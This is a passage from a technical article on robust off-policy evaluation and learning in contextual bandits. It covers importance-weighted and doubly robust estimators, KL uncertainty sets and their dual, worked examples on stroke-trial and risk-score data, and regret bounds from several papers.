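# Wasserstein and KL uncertainty sets for robust off-policy evaluation and learning in contextual bandits

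## Evaluating a policy from logged data when the environment changes

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using records that a different rule produced. For example, a hospital might use years of notes on stroke patients' drugs and outcomes to estimate how a new prescribing rule would have performed, without trying it on anyone. Off-policy learning uses the same kind of records to search for a good rule. Most methods for either task assume that the rule will run in the environment that produced the records. Distributionally robust methods drop this assumption and compute the highest expected loss the rule could incur in any environment close to the recorded one. The result depends heavily on how the method defines closeness.

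### The contextual bandit

The usual model of such records is the contextual bandit. A decision-maker sees a context $x$, chooses an action $a$ from a finite list, and incurs a cost $y$. On a stroke ward, the context might be a patient's age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. The actions are to prescribe aspirin with heparin or to prescribe neither, and the cost counts complications and deaths over the next two weeks. A policy $\pi$ gives each action a probability $\pi(a\mid x)$ in each context. The model assumes that contexts are drawn independently from one distribution $P$, regardless of earlier actions. This assumption is restrictive in medicine because a treatment often changes the patient's later state, as *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) points out.

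Write $\mu(x,a)$ for the expected cost of action $a$ in context $x$. The expected cost of a policy is then

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big(\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(x,a)\Big).$$

The log holds $n$ triples $(x_i,a_i,y_i)$ of context, action and cost, with the actions chosen by a logging policy $\pi_0$. Each triple contains the cost of the chosen action only. If a patient received heparin, for example, the log doesn't include the outcome they would have had without it. Similarly, a website's log shows whether a visitor clicked the advertisement on the page, but not whether they would have clicked a different one.

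The average cost in the log is the logging policy's cost, and it can be a poor guide to the cost of any other policy. Comparing the two treatment groups directly does not help much either, because if doctors gave the drug mainly to mild cases, the drug group will look healthy whether or not the drug works.

### Two estimators and what they need

One way to handle the missing costs is to fit an outcome model $\hat\mu(x,a)$ to the log and average its predictions over the actions that the new policy would choose. But most of the logged data covers actions that the logging policy favored, so the model may be least accurate for the actions that the new policy would choose.

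The importance-weighted estimator uses no outcome model. It reweights the recorded costs:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IW}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,y_i .$$

Suppose the logging policy gave heparin to 20% of patients of some type and the new policy would give it to all of them. Each recorded patient of that type who received heparin then gets a weight of five, and the others get a weight of zero. The weighted estimate is unbiased because, in a given context $x$, the logging policy picks $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ and the weight divides by the same probability, leaving $\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\mu(x,a)$. However, its variance can be high because a few heavily weighted patients can largely determine it.

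The cancellation works only if there is something to divide by. That is the overlap condition: whenever $\pi(a\mid x)>0$, also $\pi_0(a\mid x)>0$. Many papers assume more, namely that $\pi_0(a\mid x)\ge p_{\min}>0$ for every context and action, so that no weight can exceed $1/p_{\min}$. A ward that always follows one fixed protocol produces a log without overlap for any rule that departs from the protocol. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, restate the bias that follows when overlap fails:

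$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big(\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)=0}\pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(x,a)\Big).$$

The estimate omits the entire contribution of actions that were never tried in the logged data. When outcomes are non-negative rewards, this makes a new policy that uses those actions look worse than it is. With non-negative costs, the policy looks better than it is, because each untried action enters the average at a cost of zero.

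Besides overlap, the evaluation requires unconfoundedness. Given the recorded context, the choice of action must be independent of how the patient would have fared under each treatment. If doctors acted on something they saw but didn't record, no reweighting of the logged data can make the comparison valid.

The doubly robust estimator combines the weights with an outcome model. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, applied it to contextual bandits, borrowing a much older idea from statistics:

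$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat\mu(x_i,a)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(y_i-\hat\mu(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big).$$

The model's prediction serves as a baseline, and the weighted term corrects it wherever the log has an observed cost. The estimator uses $\hat\pi_0$ because the analyst may have to estimate the logging policy. Let $\Delta=\hat\mu-\mu$ be the error of the outcome model and $\rho=\pi_0/\hat\pi_0$ the ratio of true to estimated logging probabilities. In the longer 2015 paper, if the outcome model is fitted on separate data and the logging policy does not change over time, the bias equals in magnitude the average of the product $(1-\rho)\Delta$ over the contexts and the new policy's actions.

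Suppose the outcome model overstates every cost by 0.1 and the estimated probabilities make $\rho=0.9$ everywhere. The doubly robust bias is 0.01, whereas the outcome model alone would be off by 0.1 and importance weighting alone by a tenth of the policy's true cost. "Doubly" refers only to the fact that the bias vanishes if either the outcome model or the estimated probabilities are exactly right.

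Dudík and colleagues converted nine public classification datasets into bandit problems by hiding the loss for every label except a randomly chosen one, and repeated this 500 times for each dataset. Importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, as expected when the logging probabilities are known, while the linear outcome model had a much larger bias. Of the two unbiased estimators, the doubly robust one had the smaller overall error because its estimates varied less. However, they trained the policy on a random half of each dataset and evaluated it on the other half, so the environment did not change.

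### "Robust" in two senses

A doubly robust estimator protects against errors in the analyst's models of costs and of the logging policy, but not against a changed environment, because the analysis assumes that the context and cost distributions are fixed. *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) explicitly distinguishes this meaning of "robust" from robustness to a changed environment, to avoid confusion between the two.

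An estimator can be both doubly robust and distributionally robust. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, build a doubly robust estimator of a worst-case value. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (2026) also combines the two properties, as its title indicates, but its literature review still classifies most off-policy methods as not robust to distribution shift.

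### Context shift and cost shift

An environment can change in the mix of contexts that arrive or in the costs that follow a given context and action.

A change in the mix of contexts is a context shift. Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, give the example of a drug that works in a randomised trial but works less well in local hospitals. Trials admit patients by strict criteria, while local hospitals treat anyone who comes in. The average result can therefore differ even if the drug has the same effect on each kind of patient as it did in the trial.

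Shen and colleagues illustrated the effect with data from the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 19,435 patients. They removed a random half of the training patients who were not fully conscious and left the costs unchanged. A policy that assigned treatment by coin flip had an expected cost of 0.28 on the reduced training data and 0.38 on the test data, where none of these patients had been removed. The expected cost was more than a third higher on the test data even though the treatments' effects on each patient had not changed. Because the experimenters created this shift themselves, the result does not estimate how much real hospitals differ from trials.

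In a cost shift, the same context and action lead to different costs. For example, the same patient on the same drug may do worse on a ward with fewer nurses to watch for bleeding. Blanchet and colleagues give the example of young, well-educated customers in the United States, who store their files with cloud services, while customers with the same recorded characteristics in some emerging markets may prefer to buy flash drives. A recommendation rule learned from the American customers would then fail in those markets.

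The distinction matters because the two shifts leave different evidence. Contexts can often be observed in the new environment before anyone has acted there. For example, a hospital can list its patients without treating them by the new rule. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift* (Kato, Uehara and Yasui, 2020) uses contexts observed in this way. It shows that under a context shift the standard estimators do not converge to the policy's true value in the new environment. Its correction multiplies each logged record's weight by the density ratio, which is the frequency of the record's context in the new environment divided by its frequency in the old one. Even a perfectly run trial does not supply this ratio, so the analyst must estimate it from contexts in both environments. The method assumes the ratio is bounded, which rules out contexts that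 occur in the new environment but never occurred in the old one.

Unlike a context shift, a cost shift cannot be observed until someone acts in the new environment and records what happens. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that an analyst should correct for a context shift directly and keep the worst-case treatment for cost shifts, because guarding against every possible mix of contexts is needlessly conservative when the actual mix can be measured. This argument is sound for a hospital that already has its patient list. It is weaker for the firms that Blanchet and colleagues have in mind, which are about to enter a market where they have little data of any kind and where both shifts may happen together. The density ratio also cannot correct for contexts that are in the new environment but missing from the log, even if the patient list reveals them.

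### The worst-case value

When the new environment is unknown, an analyst can still name a collection of environments that seem possible and ask how badly the policy could do in any of them. The collection is the uncertainty set. It contains every distribution within a chosen distance, the radius $\varepsilon$, of a nominal distribution $P$, which is the training distribution or an estimate of it. The worst-case value of a policy is

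$$V_{\mathrm{wc}}(\pi)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U_\varepsilon(P)}\mathbb{E}_Q(\text{cost of }\pi).$$

The supremum is the smallest upper bound on the expected cost over all distributions in the set. It equals the maximum when some distribution attains it. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) brought this formulation to logged bandit data in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning in Offline Contextual Bandits*. They and many later papers use rewards instead of costs, so the worst case is an infimum. Defining cost as negative reward converts between the two forms.

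In the formula above, $Q$ can be a joint distribution over contexts and costs, with one radius for everything. Shen and colleagues separate the two shifts and give each its own radius, $\varepsilon_x$ for contexts and $\varepsilon_c$ for costs:

$$V_{\mathrm{wc}}(\pi)=\sup_{Q_X\in\mathcal U_{\varepsilon_x}(P_X)}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_X}\Big(\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\sup_{Q_{x,a}\in\,\mathcal U_{\varepsilon_c}(P_{x,a})}\mathbb{E}_{Q_{x,a}}(y)\Big).$$

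The inner step makes the cost distribution for each context and action as bad as $\varepsilon_c$ permits. Given these costs, the outer step makes the distribution of contexts as bad as $\varepsilon_x$ permits. Because the inner step handles every context-action pair separately, all treatments can get worse for all patients at once. This makes the problem easier to solve and the answer more pessimistic than they would be if one limit covered all pairs together. Wang and colleagues keep only the inner step and leave the context distribution unchanged.

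A worst-case value is an upper bound on the policy's true expected loss if the new environment lies in the set. If the environment lies outside, the bound may still hold, but it is not guaranteed. A larger radius makes the set larger but may still exclude the environment of concern, depending on which distance defines the set. The two main choices are KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same events, and Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

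### Support, absolute continuity and a four-score example

The support of a discrete distribution is the set of values that have positive probability. For a continuous distribution, where single values have probability zero, the support is the smallest closed set that has probability one. A distribution $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, written $Q\ll P$, if every event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$.

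With finitely many values, $Q\ll P$ means that the support of $Q$ lies inside the support of $P$. With continuous distributions, the condition is stronger. Suppose $P$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $Q$ puts all its probability on 0.5. The support of $Q$ lies inside that of $P$, but $P$ assigns probability zero to 0.5, so $Q$ is not absolutely continuous with respect to $P$.

Overlap is the same type of condition, applied to actions. A hospital can secure overlap by randomising some treatments while it collects data, but it cannot control which patients a different hospital will receive.

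In a small example, patients arrive with a risk score of 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the policy being evaluated has an expected cost of $x^2$ at score $x$. We assume that these costs and both distributions are known, so there is no estimation error.

| Risk score $x$ | Expected cost $x^2$ | Training distribution $P$ | New environment $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
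| 3 | 9 | 0 | 0.1 |

Under $P$ the expected cost is $0.3\cdot1+0.2\cdot4=1.1$. Under $Q$ it is $0.3\cdot1+0.2\cdot4+0.1\cdot9=2.0$. This is a pure context shift, since the cost at each score stays the same. The shift moves one patient in ten from score 0 to score 3, which accounts for the entire increase of 0.9.

The support of $P$ is $\{0,1,2\}$ and that of $Q$ is $\{0,1,2,3\}$, so $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$, but not the reverse. A log from the training environment contains no patient with score 3, however long it runs. The density ratios are 0.8, 1 and 1 at the first three scores, and at score 3 the ratio would be 0.1 divided by zero. An analyst who knew $Q$ exactly and reweighted the logged patients by the three available ratios would get 1.1 again, or about 1.22 after rescaling the weights to average one. The true figure is 2.0, which includes the cost of patients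 with score 3.

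## KL uncertainty sets and the worst-case value they give

KL divergence measures how far a new environment $Q$ is from the training distribution $P$ by the average log ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\Big(\log\frac{dQ}{dP}\Big).$$

When $x$ takes finitely many values, $dQ/dP$ is $Q(x)/P(x)$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $Q$ gives positive probability to anything that has probability zero under $P$, so a KL set contains only reweighted versions of $P$. A set of radius $\varepsilon$ still usually contains infinitely many distributions, and searching directly for the worst one is impractical, but duality reduces the problem to a search over a single number.

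### Deriving the dual

Let $f$ be the cost whose worst-case mean the analyst wants, and assume it is bounded. For any $\lambda>0$, define a distribution $Q_\lambda$ that reweights $P$ in proportion to $\exp(f/\lambda)$:

$$\frac{dQ_\lambda}{dP}=\frac{\exp(f/\lambda)}{Z_\lambda},\qquad Z_\lambda=\mathbb{E}_P\big(\exp(f/\lambda)\big).$$

For any $Q$ in the set, $\log(dQ/dP)$ equals $\log(dQ/dQ_\lambda)$ plus $\log(dQ_\lambda/dP)$, and the last term is $f/\lambda-\log Z_\lambda$. Averaging under $Q$ and rearranging gives

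$$\mathbb{E}_Q(f)=\lambda\log Z_\lambda+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_\lambda).$$

Because $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\varepsilon$ and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_\lambda)\ge 0$, the mean cost under $Q$ is at most $\varepsilon\lambda+\lambda\log Z_\lambda$ for every $\lambda$. Minimizing this expression over $\lambda$ gives the tightest such bound.

The bound is exact if some $Q_\lambda$ lies at a divergence of exactly $\varepsilon$ from $P$. When $\lambda$ is very large, $Q_\lambda$ is almost identical to $P$. As $\lambda$ falls towards zero, the divergence rises continuously towards $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability that $P$ gives to the highest possible cost. For any radius below that limit, some $\lambda$ therefore attains the bound, and

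$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q(f)=\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\varepsilon\lambda+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big(\exp(f/\lambda)\big)\Big\}.$$

The worst-case distribution is $Q_\lambda$ at the minimising $\lambda$. When the radius is at least $\log(1/p)$, this distribution puts all its probability on the highest cost, and the formula approaches that cost as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

A smaller $\lambda$ makes the worst case shift probability more sharply toward outcomes with high loss. If one outcome's loss is $\lambda$ higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

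### The risk-score example

In the risk-score example, $P$ gives probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to scores with costs 0, 1 and 4. With $\lambda=5.33$, the factors $\exp(f/\lambda)$ are 1, 1.207 and 2.119. Multiplying them by the probabilities gives 0.5, 0.362 and 0.424, which sum to 1.286. Dividing by that sum gives the new weights 0.389, 0.282 and 0.330, under which the mean cost is 1.6. The KL divergence of these weights from $P$ is $1.6/5.33-\log 1.286$, or about 0.049, so 1.6 is the worst-case value at that radius.

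| Radius | $\lambda$ | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.1 |
| 0.049 | 5.33 | 0.389 | 0.282 | 0.330 | 1.6 |
| 0.150 | 3.17 | 0.309 | 0.254 | 0.436 | 2.0 |
| 1.609 or more | approaches 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.0 |

At a radius of 0.150, the worst-case value is 2.0, the same as the policy's true cost in the example's new environment. The two match only because of the choice of radius. The worst-case distribution puts 44% of patients at score 2, whereas the real one keeps that share at 20% and puts 10% at score 3. No KL set around $P$ contains a distribution with patients at score 3.

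For small radii, the worst-case value is close to the ordinary mean plus $\sqrt{2\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Var}_P(f)}$, so a KL set acts much like a penalty on variance. The variance here is 2.29, so the approximation gives 1.57 at radius 0.049 and 1.93 at radius 0.150, a little below the exact values.

Blanchet and colleagues illustrated this in a simulation with three actions whose rewards had standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. They learned linear policies from 5,000 records, using an uncertainty set of radius 0.2 for the robust policy. The robust policy chose the noisiest action less often and the steadiest action more often than the ordinary policy did.

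### Estimating the worst-case value from a log

The risk-score example assumed known costs. Si and colleagues combined the dual with importance weights to estimate the worst-case value from logged data, and Blanchet and colleagues developed the method further.

Their uncertainty set contains joint distributions over contexts and the costs of all actions. The cost $f$ in the dual is therefore the cost $Y(\pi(X))$ that an individual patient would incur under the policy, rather than the average for patients with that score. For each $\lambda$, the dual depends on the training distribution only through the mean of $\exp(Y(\pi(X))/\lambda)$. Importance weighting can estimate that mean because it is an ordinary average over the training environment. Blanchet and colleagues consider policies that choose one action in each context. A record's weight $w_i$ is therefore zero if the policy would have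 chosen a different action, and otherwise one divided by the logging policy's probability of the recorded action. Stated in costs, their estimate is

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{wc}}(\pi)=\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\varepsilon\lambda+\lambda\log\frac{\sum_i w_i\exp(y_i/\lambda)}{\sum_i w_i}\Big\}.$$

The calculation runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting value of $\lambda$ and compute $\exp(y_i/\lambda)$ for every record.
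2. Multiply each result by the record's weight, add them up, and divide by the total weight.
3. Compute the first and second derivatives of the expression in braces and take a Newton step, which changes $\lambda$ by minus the first derivative divided by the second.
4. Repeat until $\lambda$ stops changing, then evaluate the expression in braces.

The expression is convex in $\lambda$, so the search cannot end in a false minimum.

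The importance weight must multiply the exponential, not the cost inside it. Suppose the logging policy chose the new policy's action with probability 0.2, so the weight is 5, and both the cost and $\lambda$ equal 1. Weighting the exponential gives $0.2\cdot5\cdot e = e$, or about 2.7, which is the correct mean. Weighting the cost first gives $0.8+0.2e^5$, or about 30. Blanchet and colleagues point out that an earlier estimator weights the cost first and does not converge to the worst-case value, however large the log is.

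Dividing by the total weight instead of $n$ also matters more than in ordinary evaluation. Let $S$ be the average weight, which equals one in expectation. Dividing by $n$ adds a term $\lambda\log S$ to the expression, which changes the effective radius from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+\log S$. If $\varepsilon+\log S$ is negative, the minimum is minus infinity. With a radius of 0.049, this happens whenever $S$ falls below 0.952. For 1,000 records and a logging probability of 0.2, $S$ has a standard deviation of about 0.063, so more than a fifth of samples would give a meaningless answer. Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022) also show in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* that unnormalised weights make the robust estimate degenerate, even under the overlap conditions that make them well behaved in ordinary evaluation.

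### Error, regret and the lower bound

Blanchet and colleagues assume that the logging policy is known and satisfies overlap, that unconfoundedness holds, and that outcomes are bounded. They also require every possible outcome to have some minimum probability, or density, given any context and action. Under these conditions they prove a central limit theorem. When the minimising $\lambda$ is positive, $\sqrt n\,(\hat V_{\mathrm{wc}}(\pi)-V_{\mathrm{wc}}(\pi))$ converges to a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

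$$\sigma^2=\frac{\lambda^2}{\big(\mathbb{E}\,e^{Y/\lambda}\big)^2}\;\mathbb{E}\Big(\frac{\big(e^{Y/\lambda}-\mathbb{E}\,e^{Y/\lambda}\big)^2}{\pi_0(\pi(X)\mid X)}\Big),\qquad Y=Y(\pi(X)).$$

The typical error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the log halves it. Because the estimate divides by the logging probability, it is noisier when the log contains few examples of the new policy's actions. If the minimising $\lambda$ is zero, the error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

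For learning, the learner selects the policy in a class $\Pi$ with the lowest estimated worst-case value. The regret of this policy is its true worst-case value minus the lowest true worst-case value in the class. With high probability, the regret is at most a constant times $\kappa(\Pi)/\sqrt n$, where the entropy integral $\kappa(\Pi)$ measures how many substantially different policies the class contains. For a finite class, $\kappa(\Pi)$ is at most $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|}$. The regret bound does not depend on the radius of the uncertainty set.

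A lower bound also holds when there are two actions and the radius is at most 0.226. If $n\ge\kappa(\Pi)^2$, then for any learning method, some environment gives an expected regret of at least $M\kappa(\Pi)/(100\sqrt n)$, where $M$ is the range of the outcomes. No method can therefore guarantee a better rate than $n^{-1/2}$ across all the environments in the theorem. The lower bound covers a wider class of environments than the upper bound because it drops the minimum-probability condition.

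The constants differ much more than the rates. For continuous outcomes, the leading term of the upper bound is about $232\,\kappa(\Pi)/(b\,p_{\min}\sqrt n)$, where $b$ is the minimum density and $p_{\min}$ is the minimum logging probability. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, $b$ takes its best possible value of 1, $p_{\min}$ is 0.2 and $\kappa(\Pi)$ is 1. Regret can then never exceed 1, but the bound stays above 1 until the log has about 1.3 million records. The theorem shows how regret shrinks as the log grows, but a hospital could not use it to decide whether its log is large enough.

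The journal version, *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, includes an application to voting data.

### When the logging policy is unknown

Doctors rarely record how likely they were to choose each treatment. An analyst can estimate these probabilities with a flexible model, but such models often converge slowly, and their errors carry over into an estimate that relies only on weighting. Kallus and colleagues address this problem with a doubly robust version of the worst-case estimate.

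An ordinary doubly robust estimator needs only one outcome model, for the expected cost. The KL dual requires the mean of $\exp(Y/\lambda)$, which changes with $\lambda$. A direct extension would fit a separate regression for every $\lambda$ the search might evaluate.

Kallus and colleagues avoid this by using the condition that identifies the best $\lambda$. Write $W_0=\mathbb{E}(e^{Y/\lambda})$ and $W_1=\mathbb{E}(Ye^{Y/\lambda})$, again with $Y=Y(\pi(X))$. Setting the derivative of the dual to zero gives

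$$\frac{W_1}{\lambda W_0}-\log W_0=\varepsilon.$$

The left side is the divergence of $Q_\lambda$ from $P$, so the condition places the worst-case distribution exactly on the edge of the set. Their procedure first computes a rough $\lambda$, for example with the normalised weighted estimator. At that value alone, it fits one regression for $e^{Y/\lambda}$ and one for $Ye^{Y/\lambda}$. It then estimates $W_0$ by averaging

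$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\hat g_0(x_i,a)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\Big(e^{y_i/\lambda}-\hat g_0(x_i,a_i)\Big),$$

where $\hat g_0$ is the fitted regression for $e^{Y/\lambda}$. It estimates $W_1$ in the same way and solves the condition above for the final $\lambda$. Small errors in the fitted models have no first-order effect on these equations, so regressions at a nearby $\lambda$ are good enough. The procedure also fits each model on different records from those it evaluates, so that overfitting does not leak into the estimate.

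As in ordinary doubly robust evaluation, the errors in the regressions and the logging probabilities then affect the estimate mainly through their product. If both errors shrink like $n^{-1/4}$, their product shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. Under conditions of this kind, the estimate converges at the $n^{-1/2}$ rate and has the lowest possible large-sample variance. The weighted estimator doesn't reach that minimum even when the logging probabilities are known.

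Learning is harder because each candidate policy has its own best $\lambda$, so Kallus and colleagues return to a continuum of regressions. They also assume that the best $\lambda$ is bounded below by a positive constant across the policy class. Under this assumption, they obtain regret of order $n^{-1/2}$ with estimated logging probabilities.

### Binary costs

Many logs record only a binary outcome, such as whether a patient survived or a visitor clicked. With these logs, a joint KL set can give a useful worst-case value without affecting which policy the analyst chooses.

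Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 1 with probability $p$ and a cost of 0 otherwise. The factor $\exp(f/\lambda)$ takes only two values, so the worst case raises the probability of every bad outcome by the same factor. The worst-case probability $q$ is the solution above $p$ of

$$q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}=\varepsilon.$$

This $q$ increases with $p$. At a radius of 0.05, a policy with a 10% failure rate has a worst-case failure rate of 20.7%, and a policy with a 12% failure rate has a worst-case rate of 23.4%. At any radius, the policy with the lower failure rate also has the lower worst-case rate, unless both worst-case rates are 100%.

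Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved this for classification, where the binary cost is an error. When the worst-case error rate is below 1, it ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate on the training distribution. Their theorem covers KL divergence and the wider family of f-divergences, which also compare distributions through the ratio $dQ/dP$. They attribute the result to both the binary loss and the flexibility of the set, which lets the worst case reweight individual examples without regard to any structure in the shift.

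In *Factored DRO*, Mu, Chandak and colleagues (2022) observed the same degeneracy in contextual bandits. They noted that the voting outcomes Blanchet and colleagues used were originally binary and became non-binary only after a different offset was applied for each action.

### Separate sets for contexts and costs

Mu and colleagues respond by giving context shifts and cost shifts their own KL sets, with radii $\varepsilon_x$ and $\varepsilon_c$. They apply the dual twice. The first application gives the worst-case cost of each action in each context:

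$$\bar\mu(x,a)=\inf_{\lambda_c>0}\Big\{\varepsilon_c\lambda_c+\lambda_c\log\mathbb{E}\big(e^{Y/\lambda_c}\mid x,a\big)\Big\}.$$

The second application reweights the contexts, using those costs:

$$V_{\mathrm{wc}}(\pi)=\inf_{\lambda_x>0}\Big\{\varepsilon_x\lambda_x+\lambda_x\log\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_X}\exp\Big(\frac{\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\bar\mu(x,a)}{\lambda_x}\Big)\Big\}.$$

Even with binary outcomes, the average cost within a context can take any value between 0 and 1, so reweighting contexts can distinguish a policy that fails equally often in every context from one that fails much more often in one of them. Suppose two contexts are equally common and an analyst must choose between policies A and B. The table gives the probability of a cost of 1, using a radius of 0.05 both for the joint set and for the set that reweights contexts while holding costs fixed.

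| Policy | Context 1 | Context 2 | Average | Worst case, joint set | Worst case, contexts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.200 | 0.335 | 0.231 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.210 | 0.347 | 0.210 |

A has the higher worst-case value over the joint set, as well as the higher ordinary average. B has the higher worst-case value over the context set, because a population with more patients in context 2 would lower A's value without changing B's.

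The example works only because the analyst cannot combine the policies. A policy that followed A in context 1 and B in context 2 would beat both under every mix of contexts. Mu and colleagues make the same point by assuming that the policy class is misspecified, meaning it cannot choose the best action in every context. If it could, a context shift would change the policies' expected costs but not which policy is best. If costs are binary and the radius is the same everywhere, a shift in costs also leaves the best action in each context unchanged, because an action's worst-case expected cost rises with its ordinary expected cost.

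The separate sets require two radii instead of one and stronger assumptions about the data. Mu and colleagues assume a known context distribution and a finite list of contexts, each with some minimum probability, and obtain a sampling error of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. For continuous contexts, they estimate the conditional mean of the exponential with a Taylor series and fitted models, but without the same guarantee.

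*Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi et al., 2021) restricts the set further. An expert names the variables whose distribution may change, such as age when a model moves from a large city hospital to a small rural one. Their distribution may shift only within a stated divergence, and the conditional distribution of the remaining variables stays fixed. The method assumes that the named variables have no causes among the other recorded variables and that there is no unmeasured confounding. The restriction excludes many implausible worst cases, but the resulting bound depends on the expert's list being complete.

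### Later results on rates

Wang and colleagues guard against cost shifts alone, so their KL constraint applies within each context. The best $\lambda$ can therefore vary with the context, and the analyst has to estimate a function instead of a single number. Their doubly robust estimate of a policy's value is still asymptotically normal even when the fitted models converge more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$. Their learned policy has regret of order $\kappa(\Pi)n^{-1/2}$, and they give a lower bound of the same order. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, notes that Wang and colleagues make additional assumptions about how fast an empirical risk minimiser converges.

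Mandal considers only shifts in the context distribution, with two actions, treating and not treating. Let $\tau(x)$ be the amount by which treatment reduces expected cost in context $x$. He scores a policy by how much it improves on making the opposite decision in every context. This score is the mean of $(2\pi(x)-1)\tau(x)$, and he takes its worst case over the context distributions in the uncertainty set. He assumes bounded outcomes, overlap, no unmeasured confounding, and errors in the outcome and logging models that shrink like $n^{-\beta}$ and $n^{-\gamma}$, respectively, under every distribution in the set. For a policy class with $d$ parameters, regret is then of order $n^{-(\beta+\gamma)}+\sqrt{d\log n/n}$.

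His main result improves the second term under a margin condition, which limits how many people have a treatment effect close to zero:

$$P\big(|\tau(X)|\le t\big)\le(t/t_0)^\alpha\quad\text{for } 0\le t\le t_0.$$

A larger $\alpha$ means fewer near-ties between actions. The second term becomes $n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, with 10,000 records the term is 0.01 at $\alpha=0$ and about 0.002 at $\alpha=1$, and it approaches 0.0001 as $\alpha$ grows. This is consistent with the lower bound of Wang and colleagues, because that bound concerns the hardest environments, which the margin condition excludes.

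To get the faster rate, Mandal also has to estimate the dual variables on one part of the data and select the policy on another. Using the same records to choose the dual variables and evaluate the policy would make the worst case look too mild by an amount of order $n^{-1/2}$, which would cancel the gain. For KL sets, he also assumes in the proof that the optimal $\lambda$ is bounded away from zero and that the size of the treatment effect varies across people.

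These conditions limit the result's practical value. The term $n^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$ remains, so if both fitted models converge at $n^{-1/4}$, regret still shrinks only at $n^{-1/2}$. The margin condition also requires the policy class to contain the rule that treats exactly those with $\tau(x)\ge0$. That rule is optimal for every mix of contexts, so ordinary and robust learning have the same target whenever the faster rate applies.

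Mandal also ran an experiment modelled on GAIN, a Californian welfare-to-work programme. The original individual records cannot be publicly redistributed, so he simulated people with five characteristics, including age, education and earlier earnings. He trained on 400 people from each of Riverside, San Diego and Tulare counties, and tested on 1,500 from each of Alameda, Butte and Los Angeles. The policies were depth-two decision trees, the KL radius was 0.4, and he averaged the results over 12 random seeds.

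He deliberately reversed the effect of education between the training and test counties. For a person of average age with two more years of schooling than the county average, job training raises the chance of employment by 36 percentage points in Riverside and lowers it by 17 points in Alameda.

Mandal reports that the KL and CVaR versions beat ordinary learning in the training counties. His CVaR set lets the probability of any context grow by at most a fixed factor, here $1/0.3$. For the test counties, he claims a significant improvement only for CVaR, in Alameda and Butte among others. He shows this comparison in a chart and does not give the values in the text. The reversal changes the effect of treatment on people with the same education relative to their county, so it is largely a cost shift, but his uncertainty sets allow only the mix of contexts to change. His theorems therefore do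 not explain the improvement in the test counties, and the experiment gives little evidence of how well a KL set protects against the shifts it was designed for.

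## Why KL sets fail when the new environment has different support

Suppose the new environment $Q$ gives positive probability to a context that never occurs under the training distribution $P$. Then $Q$ is not absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, so $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is infinite. A KL set around $P$ contains only distributions whose divergence from $P$ is at most a finite radius, so it cannot contain $Q$, however large the radius.

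The infinite value is more than a convention. In the risk-score example, $Q$ has 10% of patients at score 3 and $P$ has none. Suppose instead that a small share $\delta$ of the training population had score 3, with the other shares scaled down to make room. The divergence of $Q$ from this population would be

$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{\delta}+0.4\log 0.8-0.9\log(1-\delta).$$

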